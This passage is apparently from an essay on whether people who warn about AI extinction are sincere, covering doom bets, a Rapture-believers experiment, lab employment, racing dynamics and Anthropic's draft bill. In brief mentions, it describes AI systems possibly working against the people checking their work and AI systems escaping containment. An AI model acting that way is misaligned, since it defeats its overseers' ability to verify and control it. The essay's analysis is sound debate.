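| 10% | none | 29% |
| 20% | none | 2% |

An observer who knows only that somebody accepted the 13-year bet can't tell whether they fear extinction or just need cash.

The calculation also assumes that the borrower can't get money more cheaply elsewhere. The economist Scott Sumner asked under Caplan's post, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Extinction cancels every debt, not just the one to Caplan. Someone with savings that earn 2% can spend $100 of them today, which will leave them $129 poorer in 2030 if the world survives. Caplan's terms would cost them $200, so they should refuse even if they are sure that everyone will die. Someone who pays 6% on an existing debt should accept even if they have no fear of AI, because they can use Caplan's $100 to pay off debt that would have grown to $213 by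 2030.

### Why the lender's security is the borrower's problem

Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will pay. One commenter thought the bet depended most on whether both men, or their estates, would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky might be a less reliable borrower the more strongly he believes in doom, since a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save money for afterwards.

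The lender could ask for collateral, but that would defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who has to lock up $200 to guarantee repayment gives up the use of $200 now to receive $100 now. The pessimist benefits only by spending money they would otherwise still have on the repayment date, and a careful lender wants to prevent that.

Colbourn ran into this difficulty with a much larger sum. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes how Vasco Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice. Grilo had given mostly to a fund that mainly supports AI safety work, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause. He put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year,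 so almost his only worry was that he would not be paid. He estimated that his money would otherwise grow by 5% a year in shares, so he would come out ahead if he received at least 60% of what Colbourn owed.

Colbourn had offered to bet up to $250,000, with his rental house as a last resort for payment. But he had heard that a contract using the house as security might not be enforceable. In the end, Grilo relied on what he knew of Colbourn's character.

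Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay the money because of doom at about 50%, just above the 46% in the table, so he seemed to be acting on his stated credence. But other forum members pointed out that he could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and repaid about €15,000. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him without a stable income, and that his only loans, secured on cryptocurrency, charged about 10% interest, which might rise to 15%. Even at 15% he would have owed less than €17,000. He agreed that his main motive was to show publicly that he was serious. One critic thought such bets slightly harmful, because they look like statements about probability when the bettor is paying for publicity.

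The objection is fair if someone wants to infer Colbourn's exact credence from the bet's terms. It is weaker as a challenge to Colbourn's sincerity, because a person who privately thought the risk negligible would be paying at least €10,000 to pretend otherwise. Smaller bets are weaker evidence of sincerity. One commenter said of the $100 bet that a trivial sum spread over 13 years did not seem like a costly way to show sincerity about the fate of the world.

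### What a refusal means

In April 2026 Colbourn also accepted a bet with Caplan, under which he received $250 and agreed to pay back $500, adjusted for inflation, at the start of 2030. Caplan says that in nine years nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him, despite Yudkowsky's many followers. He also says he has never met an AI "doomer" who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years, as he thinks they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

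Under the new terms, Caplan would double his money in under four years instead of 13, which he calls a much better deal for him than the original bet. He argues that people who fear AI should nevertheless be keener to bet now, because AI has advanced faster than most people expected in 2017.

For someone with Hubinger's credence, refusing is clearly right. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years gives about a 4% chance of extinction before the bet ends. The deal would make sense for him only if he would want a real return of about 19% a year to wait for money even with no risk of extinction. Caplan could infer from a refusal that Hubinger is not desperate for cash.

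If the chance of extinction over ten years is 95%, the chance of extinction before 2030 is about two-thirds. A borrower who believes this would receive $250 and expect to repay about $165 on average, so Caplan has good reason to be surprised that so few such people want the bet. Some of them have savings, which are cheaper to draw on, and some may not bother for $250. Someone who expects extinction in 2032 would also expect to lose, because the bet only covers extinction before 2030.

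Caplan's point about heavy borrowing is harder for them to answer. But banks lend against income or property, and large unsecured loans are difficult to get. A person who spends the loan and survives could go bankrupt, and many people would think it dishonest to take money they did not expect to be able to repay. When somebody suggested that a believer would spend the money and ignore the consequences, Colbourn objected that this disregard for others was what had created the danger. Someone who wants to prevent extinction would also give the money to a campaign, as Colbourn did, and so would not look like a person enjoying the end of the world.

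Public bets on extinction also put only the pessimist's reputation at risk. If Caplan wins, he can tell his readers, but if Yudkowsky wins, no one will be alive to credit him or to think less of Caplan. Even a sincere pessimist therefore has a reason not to bet.

### The followers of Harold Camping

Economists have used money to measure belief in the end of the world, in unusually favourable conditions. Harold Camping, an American radio host, taught that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. He said God would take the saved to heaven, and everyone else would suffer on a ruined Earth until its destruction on 21 October. His network, Family Radio, spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

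For *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues recruited followers outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, in the two weeks before the date. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but their church teaches that no one can know the date. The final sample was 23 Family Radio members and 29 Adventists. The researchers had excluded four others from the first group, a mother and daughter who had discussed their answers and two people who were only observers.

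The experiment went as follows:

1. Each participant looked at a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount that they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. They could also choose $5 today over all of them.
2. The researchers tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. In one version it counted with a probability of 50%, and in the other with a probability of 6%.
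3. If it counted, the researchers drew a ball. A participant who had circled that amount got a cheque dated four weeks later, and any other participant got a cheque for $5 dated that day.

Participants had no reason to misstate what they wanted, because their answers could not change which ball came out. They also answered privately, so they could not use a refusal to impress other believers.

The typical Adventist would wait four weeks for $7 rather than take $5 at once. Nearly all of Camping's followers preferred the immediate $5 to any later payment up to $500, and the one exception would have waited for $200.

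If $7 is enough to make a person wait when they are sure the world will continue, someone who turns down $500 must think the chance of it continuing is below 7/500, or 1.4%. Augenblick and colleagues therefore estimate that the typical follower was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy, which fits the certainty most followers expressed in the questionnaire.

Step 2 used two probabilities to test whether people would give up the belief when it cost them more money. Someone who accepted any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted. Given the two probabilities, insisting on $5 cost a follower about $5 on average in one version and $37 in the other. The followers' answers did not differ significantly between the two versions. Perhaps they held the belief too firmly for the cost to matter, but 23 people are too few to detect a modest effect.

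The study has other limits. About half of those who approached the table declined after reading the consent form, and some strict members refused because the task resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from offering sums large enough to count as coercive, so nobody knows what the followers would have done for $500,000. Distrust of the researchers could also explain a preference for cash today, but the Adventists trusted them enough to wait. A follower who had some doubt but thought that only complete faith would save them might also have refused the later money out of loyalty.

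### Why the same test would fail for AI

Camping's prophecy had a fixed date, his followers were nearly certain of it, and they thought money would be worthless afterwards to everyone, saved or damned. The experiment depended on all three conditions, and concern about AI differs on each.

If researchers offered the same choice to people who fear AI, nearly all of them would give the same answers as the Adventists. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over ten years is a risk of less than 0.1% in any four weeks. Someone who believes in that risk and would otherwise wait for $7 should ask for about half a cent more. Even at 95% over ten years, they should ask for only 16 cents more. A critic who concluded from such answers that people who fear AI are insincere would be wrong.

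A longer wait would make the highest estimates easier to detect. If the payment came after ten years, someone at 95% should ask for 20 times as much as an equally patient person with no fear of AI, and Bloom's professor, at 99%, should ask for 100 times as much. Someone at 10% should ask for only 11% more. Differences in patience would hide an increase that small, since even the Adventists' answers varied so much that the average amount, about $20, was nearly three times the typical one. People who fear AI also disagree about what money will be worth if they survive, so two equally worried people might ask for very different amounts.

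The followers' sincerity had no bearing on whether Camping was right. The date passed without a Rapture. Augenblick and colleagues read the 1,538 messages that members of an online forum posted in the month before and the month after. Within two hours of the predicted start, the moderator had published a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem instead. When that passed too, someone suggested that the group had forgotten daylight saving time. The revisions continued until Camping announced on 23 May that a "spiritual judgment" had occurred. A person who worries about AI could likewise pass every test of sincerity and still be completely mistaken.

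### Bets that both sides can collect

Some people have stopped trying to bet on extinction and instead bet on events that would leave both parties alive to settle. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year through 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky should accept if he thinks the chance of one or the other extreme is above one in six. But because he would win in a golden age as well as in a disaster, the bet shows how much change he expects rather than how much he fears a disaster.

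The stakes in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (August 2026) are far larger. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At those odds, they break even on average if the chance of winning is 20%. They probably put the chance somewhat higher, because they would collect when the country had just become much richer and extra money would matter less to them.

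A bet that governments will halt the building of data centres has the opposite bias. Someone who fears AI would collect in a future where they expect to live longer and have more use for the money, so they might accept worse odds than their own forecast justified. The bet would also give whoever took the other side a financial reason to help defeat the policy.

These bets test parts of the case for worrying, such as how fast AI will transform the economy, but not whether it will kill anyone. They are a fairer challenge than a bet on extinction because a worried person who is offered good odds on their own forecasts, for a sum they can afford, can't refuse on the grounds that they would be dead when the bet paid out. They may still refuse because they dislike gambling, as many sincere people do.

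## Working at an AI company while fearing AI

A job at an AI lab is harder to explain away than an unbought put or a refused bet. It takes up most of a person's working life, and it may add to the danger the person warns about. People who defend it usually rely on four premises:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI whether or not this person, or this lab, takes part.
2. The outcome will be safer with this person or lab involved than with whoever would take their place.
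3. The person could not do more good in a job outside the labs.
4. No moral rule forbids the work.

Anyone who accepts all four premises has good reason to take the job, however high their p(doom). A high p(doom) can strengthen the case, since cutting a 20% risk by a hundredth saves twice as many lives on average as cutting a 10% risk by a hundredth. To show that a lab researcher is insincere, a critic therefore has to show that the researcher doesn't really hold these premises. Showing that a premise is false would instead show that the researcher is making a mistake or doing wrong.

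### Comparative advantage and replaceability

A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they are relatively better placed to do it than other people are, even when another task matters as much. Suppose Priya, a machine-learning engineer, and Tom, a former congressional aide, both fear AI. Each could do safety research in a lab or campaign for regulation outside one. The table gives invented scores for how much each person would reduce the risk in a year of each job.

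| | Safety work in a lab | Advocacy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Priya | 10 | 6 |
| Tom | 2 | 5 |

Priya is better than Tom at both lab work and campaigning. Their scores add up to 8 if she campaigns and he works in the lab, 11 if both campaign, and 15 if she works in the lab and he campaigns. Priya should therefore work in the lab, even though she is the better campaigner. A critic who concludes from her job that she can't be worried about AI overlooks that her best choice depends on what Tom can do.

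This assumes that the lab job would stay empty without Priya. Her replaceability is the extent to which someone else would do the same work if she declined it. Suppose the lab would otherwise hire a runner-up who scores 8, and who would do nothing about AI risk if rejected. The total is still 15 if Priya takes the job, but it is 19 if she campaigns alongside Tom and the runner-up takes the job instead. When a safety job attracts more strong applicants, each of them adds less by taking it.

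Lab staff often say that their leaving would not slow anything down because someone else would do the same work. But the same reasoning reduces the credit they can take for making the lab safer. They can claim to add safety but not speed only if their likely replacement would push the technology forward just as fast and care less about the danger. That is plausible for an alignment specialist but less so for someone who trains models, as Coxon did, because a talented person in that job mostly makes the model more capable.

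### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) defends working at an AI lab in unusual detail, while accepting most of what the critics say. He is the philosopher who accepted the argument for AI risk intellectually before he felt it was true. He published the essay in November 2025, shortly before he started helping Anthropic write the "constitution" that describes how its model Claude should behave.

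He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's entire future. In his view, Anthropic, his new employer, has a serious chance of causing or playing an important part in human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power, and everyone who chooses to work there "should face this fact directly". He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

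He also doesn't think that Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He had spent much of that year writing up the most promising plan he knew, and he says it amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem. The lucky case is that controlling superintelligence doesn't require rapid scientific advances. Otherwise, people would have to rely on AI systems they barely understand to make those advances, while struggling to check the work. Some of the systems might be working against them, and a fatal mistake would leave no chance to try again. Writing the plan out in detail made him more pessimistic.

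Carlsmith does not believe that medical and economic benefits currently justify the risk of building superintelligence. He suggests that even a completely selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safer methods. The only kind of justification he accepts for trying to build it is that someone else otherwise will. He says people can abuse this reasoning, for example by saying that others will build it anyway and they want "to be part of the action". He would prefer "capability restraint", meaning coordination and enforcement that stop everyone from building superintelligence until people understand far better how to do it safely.

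Given that no such restraint exists, he thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A lab can study the most advanced models and publish its findings, demonstrate alarming model behaviour to the public, set an example for rivals, and support regulation or a pause at the right time. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He is asking whether a whole company is replaceable, and he notes that a fair comparison must include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He also says he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing these good things at great commercial cost. That is a large concession, because stopping would be the most valuable thing a lab could do in an emergency and also one of the most expensive.

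Carlsmith's own job involves writing instructions for AI systems. Many people expect the danger to come from systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions will not help much. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this objection, but he took the job anyway, partly because he thinks his background suits him to it and partly to learn how a lab works in practice. He says it might be the best way for him to help, which is a claim about comparative advantage and not about which work matters most.

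Carlsmith's essay doesn't seem like the work of someone who secretly thinks AI is safe. A person promoting Anthropic would have little reason to write that the company's plan is inadequate and that it may one day need to drop out of the race. Carlsmith has also given the explanation that Lumer thought critics were entitled to request, though they can still argue that it is a bad one.

### His answers to the objections

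Carlsmith accepts the objection that Anthropic makes the race worse by competing in it, but he thinks the benefits outweigh this, though he is "less sure than I'd like to be". He adds that Anthropic's overall effect doesn't settle whether he should work there. An employee's work normally strengthens whatever the employer is doing, but it can also counteract it, and he thinks this is true of people like Hubinger. He may be right about Hubinger, but the argument would also apply to safety work at a much more reckless company, so the company's behaviour alone would never be a reason for an employee to leave.

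Some people who favour capability restraint think the best way to work for it is from outside the labs, since labs have strong incentives to resist it. Carlsmith replies that restraint only provides more time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. He also thinks people inside labs can help bring about restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger.

Another worry is that Anthropic employs too many of the people who care about safety. They may come to think alike, hesitate to criticise the company, and leave governments and non-profits short of expertise. Carlsmith considers this a real problem and sees some advantages in having like-minded colleagues, but says he is mostly "biting the bullet", which concedes the objection without answering it. The concentration also makes it more likely that a new safety researcher at Anthropic will do work a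 colleague could have done.

Before joining, he negotiated what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve anything he writes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also tells the communications staff informally what he is planning. He recognises that social pressure, confidential information and lack of time might still keep him quiet, and says he would then have a strong reason to leave. Ten months later, Hubinger and Marks showed that Anthropic's staff can say very alarming things in public while still working there.

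A lab job might also distort Carlsmith's judgement, because his colleagues share one outlook and his pay depends on the company's success. He answers that he published his main views on AI before taking the job, and that he will keep talking to people who disagree with Anthropic. He refuses to promise that his views will never move closer to his colleagues', because he might learn something. This is reasonable, but if his views do change, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the cause was evidence or company loyalty.

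Carlsmith says that if he comes to see the job as a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave, though he thinks he is more likely to leave for more useful work elsewhere. Critics should welcome his stating these conditions in advance, since doing so makes it harder to invent excuses later. But the conditions all depend on his own future judgement, and none is an event that other people could observe.

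Holden Karnofsky, who also went to work at Anthropic, was somewhat more specific in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Speaking only for himself, he said he would stop if an AI system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, since it might shock governments and rival labs into acting, or they might laugh and carry on. The question is sensible, but it gives a lab a better excuse to race the more determined its rivals are, because its own pause would then accomplish less.

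### The case for leaving

In the posts that Nolan quotes, Coxon says his colleagues at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would act as responsibly. He thinks OpenAI's staff, by contrast, have not absorbed how much is at stake. His account is evidence that Anthropic's researchers are sincere, though he criticizes their reasons for staying. He asked people at the labs whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or use the moment to demand different conditions.

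Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, shortly before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI systems smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every leading lab to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. His new employer is METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. His move challenges the premise that no outside job does more good, because he can use much the same skills at METR without helping any lab to compete. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic even though he and Benton seem to hold similar views of the danger, so a researcher's choice of employer is a poor guide to their p(doom).

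Critics can also point out that people worried about AI helped turn one dominant lab into a race between several. Elon Musk and Sam Altman helped found OpenAI in 2015 partly because they feared what would happen if Google dominated AI. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith later worked, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, hoping to influence its approach to safety. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on extinction risk, led its first large round of investment. All of them could argue that a careful newcomer was better than leaving the field to others.

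*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a lab shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads others to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He says the strategy works best for the leading lab, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, despite many mistakes.

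The premise that someone will build powerful AI anyway looks weaker when the people who rely on it are so often the ones building the AI. Each new lab also makes it more likely that someone will build powerful AI whether or not the next founder takes part. Still, nobody can know how the last decade would have gone without these companies, and others might have built similar models a little later.

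Every competitor can argue "better me than them." Anthropic's staff can say it about OpenAI, American labs about Chinese ones, and Chinese labs about American ones. Since only one lab can be the most careful, most people who use this argument to justify getting ahead must be wrong. One of them could still be right, but the argument supports taking interesting, very well-paid work that many researchers would want anyway, so they should examine it more strictly than an argument for doing something unpleasant.

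Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, describes from experience how this can go wrong. *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026) is an open letter to the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work. He writes that he used to play down colleagues' warnings because he was "believing what I needed to believe" to continue research he loved. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time, until ChatGPT made this impossible to keep believing.

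Researchers who now put the risk at 10% can no longer reassure themselves that the danger is negligible. Because they want to continue their work, they could instead persuade themselves that their presence makes AI safer. If so, their account of their own usefulness is unreliable, but this is no reason to doubt that they are afraid, since people who saw no danger would not need that excuse.

### Why each lab may race while wanting all to stop

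Axios calls the labs' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma". An example with invented numbers shows how such a dilemma could lead people who sincerely fear AI to race to build it.

Suppose the leaders of two labs, A and B, each value humanity's survival at 100. Winning the race would raise that value by 20 and losing would lower it by 20, either because they want the profits or because they trust themselves with the technology more than they trust their rival. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if both labs slow down, 8% if one races and 10% if both race. Each figure in the table is the chance of survival multiplied by the value of survival in that case.

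| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 98, B gets 98 | A gets 74, B gets 110 |
| A races | A gets 110, B gets 74 | A gets 90, B gets 90 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 110 instead of 98 if B slows down, and 90 instead of 74 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 90, although both would get 98 if they both slowed down. A lab leader who sincerely believes in a 10% risk, and cares five times as much about survival as about winning, can therefore race and truthfully say that everyone ought to stop.

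The outcome depends on how much the leaders want to win. If winning or losing mattered only a tenth as much to them, each lab would do better to slow down, regardless of what the other did. So if a lab races, a critic can infer that its leaders care considerably about being ahead, or think that slowing down alone would barely reduce the risk.

Higher estimates of the risk change the labs' incentives. Suppose the risk is 95% if both labs race, 94% if only one does and 20% if both slow down, with winning still worth 20. Each lab gets 80 if both slow down, while a lab that breaks the agreement gets only about 7, so neither has any reason to cheat. But if a rival is already racing, a lab that slows down alone still does slightly worse than if it raced too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A lab leader with a p(doom) of 95% would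 need only good evidence that the others were slowing down before doing the same, and would have no selfish motive to resist an agreement that outsiders could verify.

Real labs have more than one rival, and some rivals may refuse any deal. Carlsmith rejects the idea that Anthropic should do what it wishes every lab would do, because some competitors appear willing to keep developing AI whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not bring about theirs. This is a reason for Anthropic not to shut down alone, but not a reason to oppose rules that would also bind those competitors.

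### Who supports limits on themselves

In the first example, a leader who fears AI and one who doesn't would both race, so racing doesn't reveal which of them is worried. A law that forced both labs to slow down would raise the worried leader's result from 90 to 98. A leader who saw no danger would get about 100 either way, minus any loss from the delay, and would have no reason to want the law. Whether leaders support a binding limit on their own lab is therefore a better test of sincerity than whether they refuse to race while the other lab continues.

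Labs can pass this test without giving anything up. A leading company might welcome rules that mainly stop smaller rivals from catching up, and anyone can support a limit that is too vague or distant to matter. For support to count, the limit has to restrict what the lab would otherwise do, and someone else has to enforce it.

By this standard, the employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, is weak evidence. The letter, which the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed, asks for tools to slow AI down because society "may need the option to buy time". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly endorses the request but notes that it concerns future coordination and does not call for a slower pace now. Fortune found the wording careful and slightly vague. Signing also took little courage at OpenAI, since Axios reports that Altman said the company had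 helped shape the language.

The letter may still help the labs coordinate. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Such knowledge matters in a stag hunt because each hunter needs to know that the others are willing. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms themselves before the government got involved, though this would take more effort than signing a letter.

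That September, Amodei proposed three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step without waiting for others, and the company had begun working with evaluators by November. This has a real but modest drawback for the company, because evaluators can report incidents it would rather keep quiet. It could also help make a later agreement possible, since rivals will not slow down together unless they can check on one another. The two steps that would slow Anthropic down depend on others, and Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

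In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July. The outside evaluators assessing the labs could have certified themselves. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but not how releasing it might harm people. The draft would also have overridden state laws on the most advanced AI and stopped states from suspending a model as a catastrophic risk.

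*Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes a company on the defensive. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legislative language. Mowshowitz answers that people who circulate a bill are showing what they are asking for. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he calls the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Hashim also credits the draft with good security provisions and some means of handling AI systems that escape containment.

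The draft is better evidence for Anthropic's critics than any employee's decision to stay, because it shows what limits the company sought when it was not addressing the public. It does not prove that the company's fears are false. Anthropic had another reason to distrust government power. Fortune reported that it had suspended two of its models entirely for several weeks that year to comply with export controls. A company can fear both superintelligence and arbitrary officials. But if it protects itself from officials by making every dangerous model harder to block, it is putting that smaller fear ahead of its fear of superintelligence.

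Amodei asked for much more in his November essay. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he wants mandatory testing and government power to block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside a company. He would also make companies wait before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, and would limit how fast the whole industry advances. He argued that, as in the prisoner's dilemma, one defector can endanger the public even if most labs behave safely. Karpf, who doesn't want Amodei to set the pace, could agree with his statement that "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution."

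These limits would bind Anthropic if they became law. One expert Stanton quotes expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, and a company risks little by supporting a bill that will probably fail. Anthropic's voluntary actions are therefore more informative. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research to improve later ones, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. Two months is a substantial delay in this industry, if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Its embedded evaluators may be able to confirm that.

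The 14 days are much shorter than the wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for everyone. Going by the example, we would expect this gap from a sincere lab, which would accept a long delay if its rivals had to accept it too, but only a short one alone. A lab that wanted a reputation for caution while giving up as little as possible would also choose a short delay. The difference would show if Congress came close to passing the longer wait, because the lab that only wanted the reputation would then start lobbying against it.

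How much restraint a sincere person should support also depends on what they believe. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His limited proposals fit that view. Carlsmith thinks nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely enough, so he should support stricter limits. He does say he favours the right kind of global ban until people understand much more. But when a reader asked why he had not signed a 2025 statement calling for such a ban, he said he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed.

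### Sincere people can still be doing wrong

A lab researcher could sincerely fear AI and still be wrong to work on it. Newport accepts that Anthropic's staff mean what they say, but condemns them for continuing their work. He guesses that many people at the labs see themselves as prophets of a technology that will either heal the world or destroy it. He thinks the labs' AI agents can do great harm without being superintelligent, and he compares the companies to people who mount Gatling guns on horses and let them loose in Times Square.

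Many legal systems treat recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) as worse than negligence (failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed). A driver who speeds past a school knowing that his brakes are failing is more to blame than one who never had them checked. Similarly, a researcher at an AI company who believes that AI might kill everyone is more to blame than one who thinks it is harmless. A critic who says that such researchers are only pretending to be afraid therefore unintentionally defends them against the more serious charge of recklessness.

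Whether these employees are reckless depends on whether the risk is justified, and small errors could have enormous consequences. Suppose a lab's existence changes the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. With about eight billion people alive, that means 40 million lives saved or lost on average, depending on whether the lab lowers or raises the risk. An employee who is 60% confident that the lab lowers the risk, and thinks it otherwise raises it by the same amount, expects it to save eight million lives on balance. That employee also accepts a 40% chance of helping to make everyone less safe, including billions of people who never agreed to it.

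Some philosophers would reject the work even if its benefits outweighed its harms. In 1973, Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and work faster. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept leaves out his integrity, meaning his right to live by his own deepest commitments and not merely to prevent what others would do. Carlsmith discusses this kind of objection only briefly. He has a reasonably strong intuition that it is right for some of the safety researchers he knows to work at AI companies, including companies that may do more harm than good.

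He has said that no private company should impose this risk on everyone, which makes the question harder for him to avoid. He could answer that a safety inspector is justified in working at a factory that shouldn't exist, because the inspector reduces a danger others created. That defence is fair for someone who studies how models deceive people, weaker for a researcher whose job is to make the next model more capable, and weaker still for the executives who decide when its training begins.

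## Profit motives and costly acts as evidence of sincerity

The executives who decide when a lab trains its next model may become very rich if the model sells, and many of their researchers hold shares. Critics therefore also argue that these people warn about AI because doing so is good for business. The charge that they don't live as if they believe their warnings doesn't explain why they would pretend to fear their own product, but a profit motive would.

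### How a warning could help the company that gives it

One version of the theory is that warning about AI's dangers advertises its power. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies worth so much need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction. Buyers may conclude that a system able to wipe out civilisation can also handle routine office work.

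Other critics see the executives' warnings as a distraction. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) points out that the executives called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. *Will AI Kill Us All?* (LaBossiere, 2026) compares the tactic to getting away with robbery by distracting people with threats of homicide.

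LaBossiere, a philosopher, also thinks that frightened governments may pass rules that rich companies can afford to follow and new competitors can't. Regulatory capture is economists' term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, writing on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

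The warnings could help the companies even if nobody is lying. Serazio quotes Coxon's assurance that his post was not a marketing stunt, and replies that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising", whether or not the speaker intends it. Vaccine makers profit from warnings about measles, but measles is still dangerous. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the tech industry has spent years promoting a myth of its own genius, so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Lennard says her argument holds regardless of what the executives believe. These critics object to the warnings' effects, so their arguments give little support to the claim that the people issuing the warnings are pretending.

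A profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence of what the speaker believes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of lab leaders who feared AI would warn the public, but only 10% of those who didn't fear it would. A listener who was initially 50% confident that a particular leader was afraid would become 86% confident after hearing that leader's warning. If warnings were so good for business that 60% of the unafraid leaders gave them too, the listener's confidence would stay at 50%. The listener would learn nothing from the warning, but would have no reason to think AI safer than before.

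### Whether the warnings pay

Serazio's own research raises a doubt about the advertising theory. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If companies thought that the threat of extinction sold software, we would expect it in their paid advertisements. Customers also have a reason to dislike the message, since the companies are admitting that they may lose control of their product. Hubinger said that he was worried about future systems and thought the risk from present ones was low, so his warning does little to promote what Anthropic sells now.

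Investors are a more likely audience, because share prices depend on future products. Marcus claims that whenever people shout that AI will kill everyone, venture capitalists "toss in billions more", and that a decade of such talk has made the labs richer and more powerful. Investment has grown, but AI systems also became far more capable during that decade, which would have attracted money anyway. Lennard notes that AI shares fell in the days after Coxon's resignation, but that period was very short, and other news may have moved prices.

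The earlier stock market calculation gives some idea of how effective the advertising would have to be. If all investors accepted Hubinger's 10% over ten years, shares would lose about 8% of their value if the danger then ended, or 23% if it continued. To leave the company better off, the same warning would have to raise investors' profit forecasts by more than about 9% in the first case or 30% in the second. An investor who had dismissed AI as a bubble might revise a forecast by that much, so the warnings could make the company money, but they could also easily lose it money.

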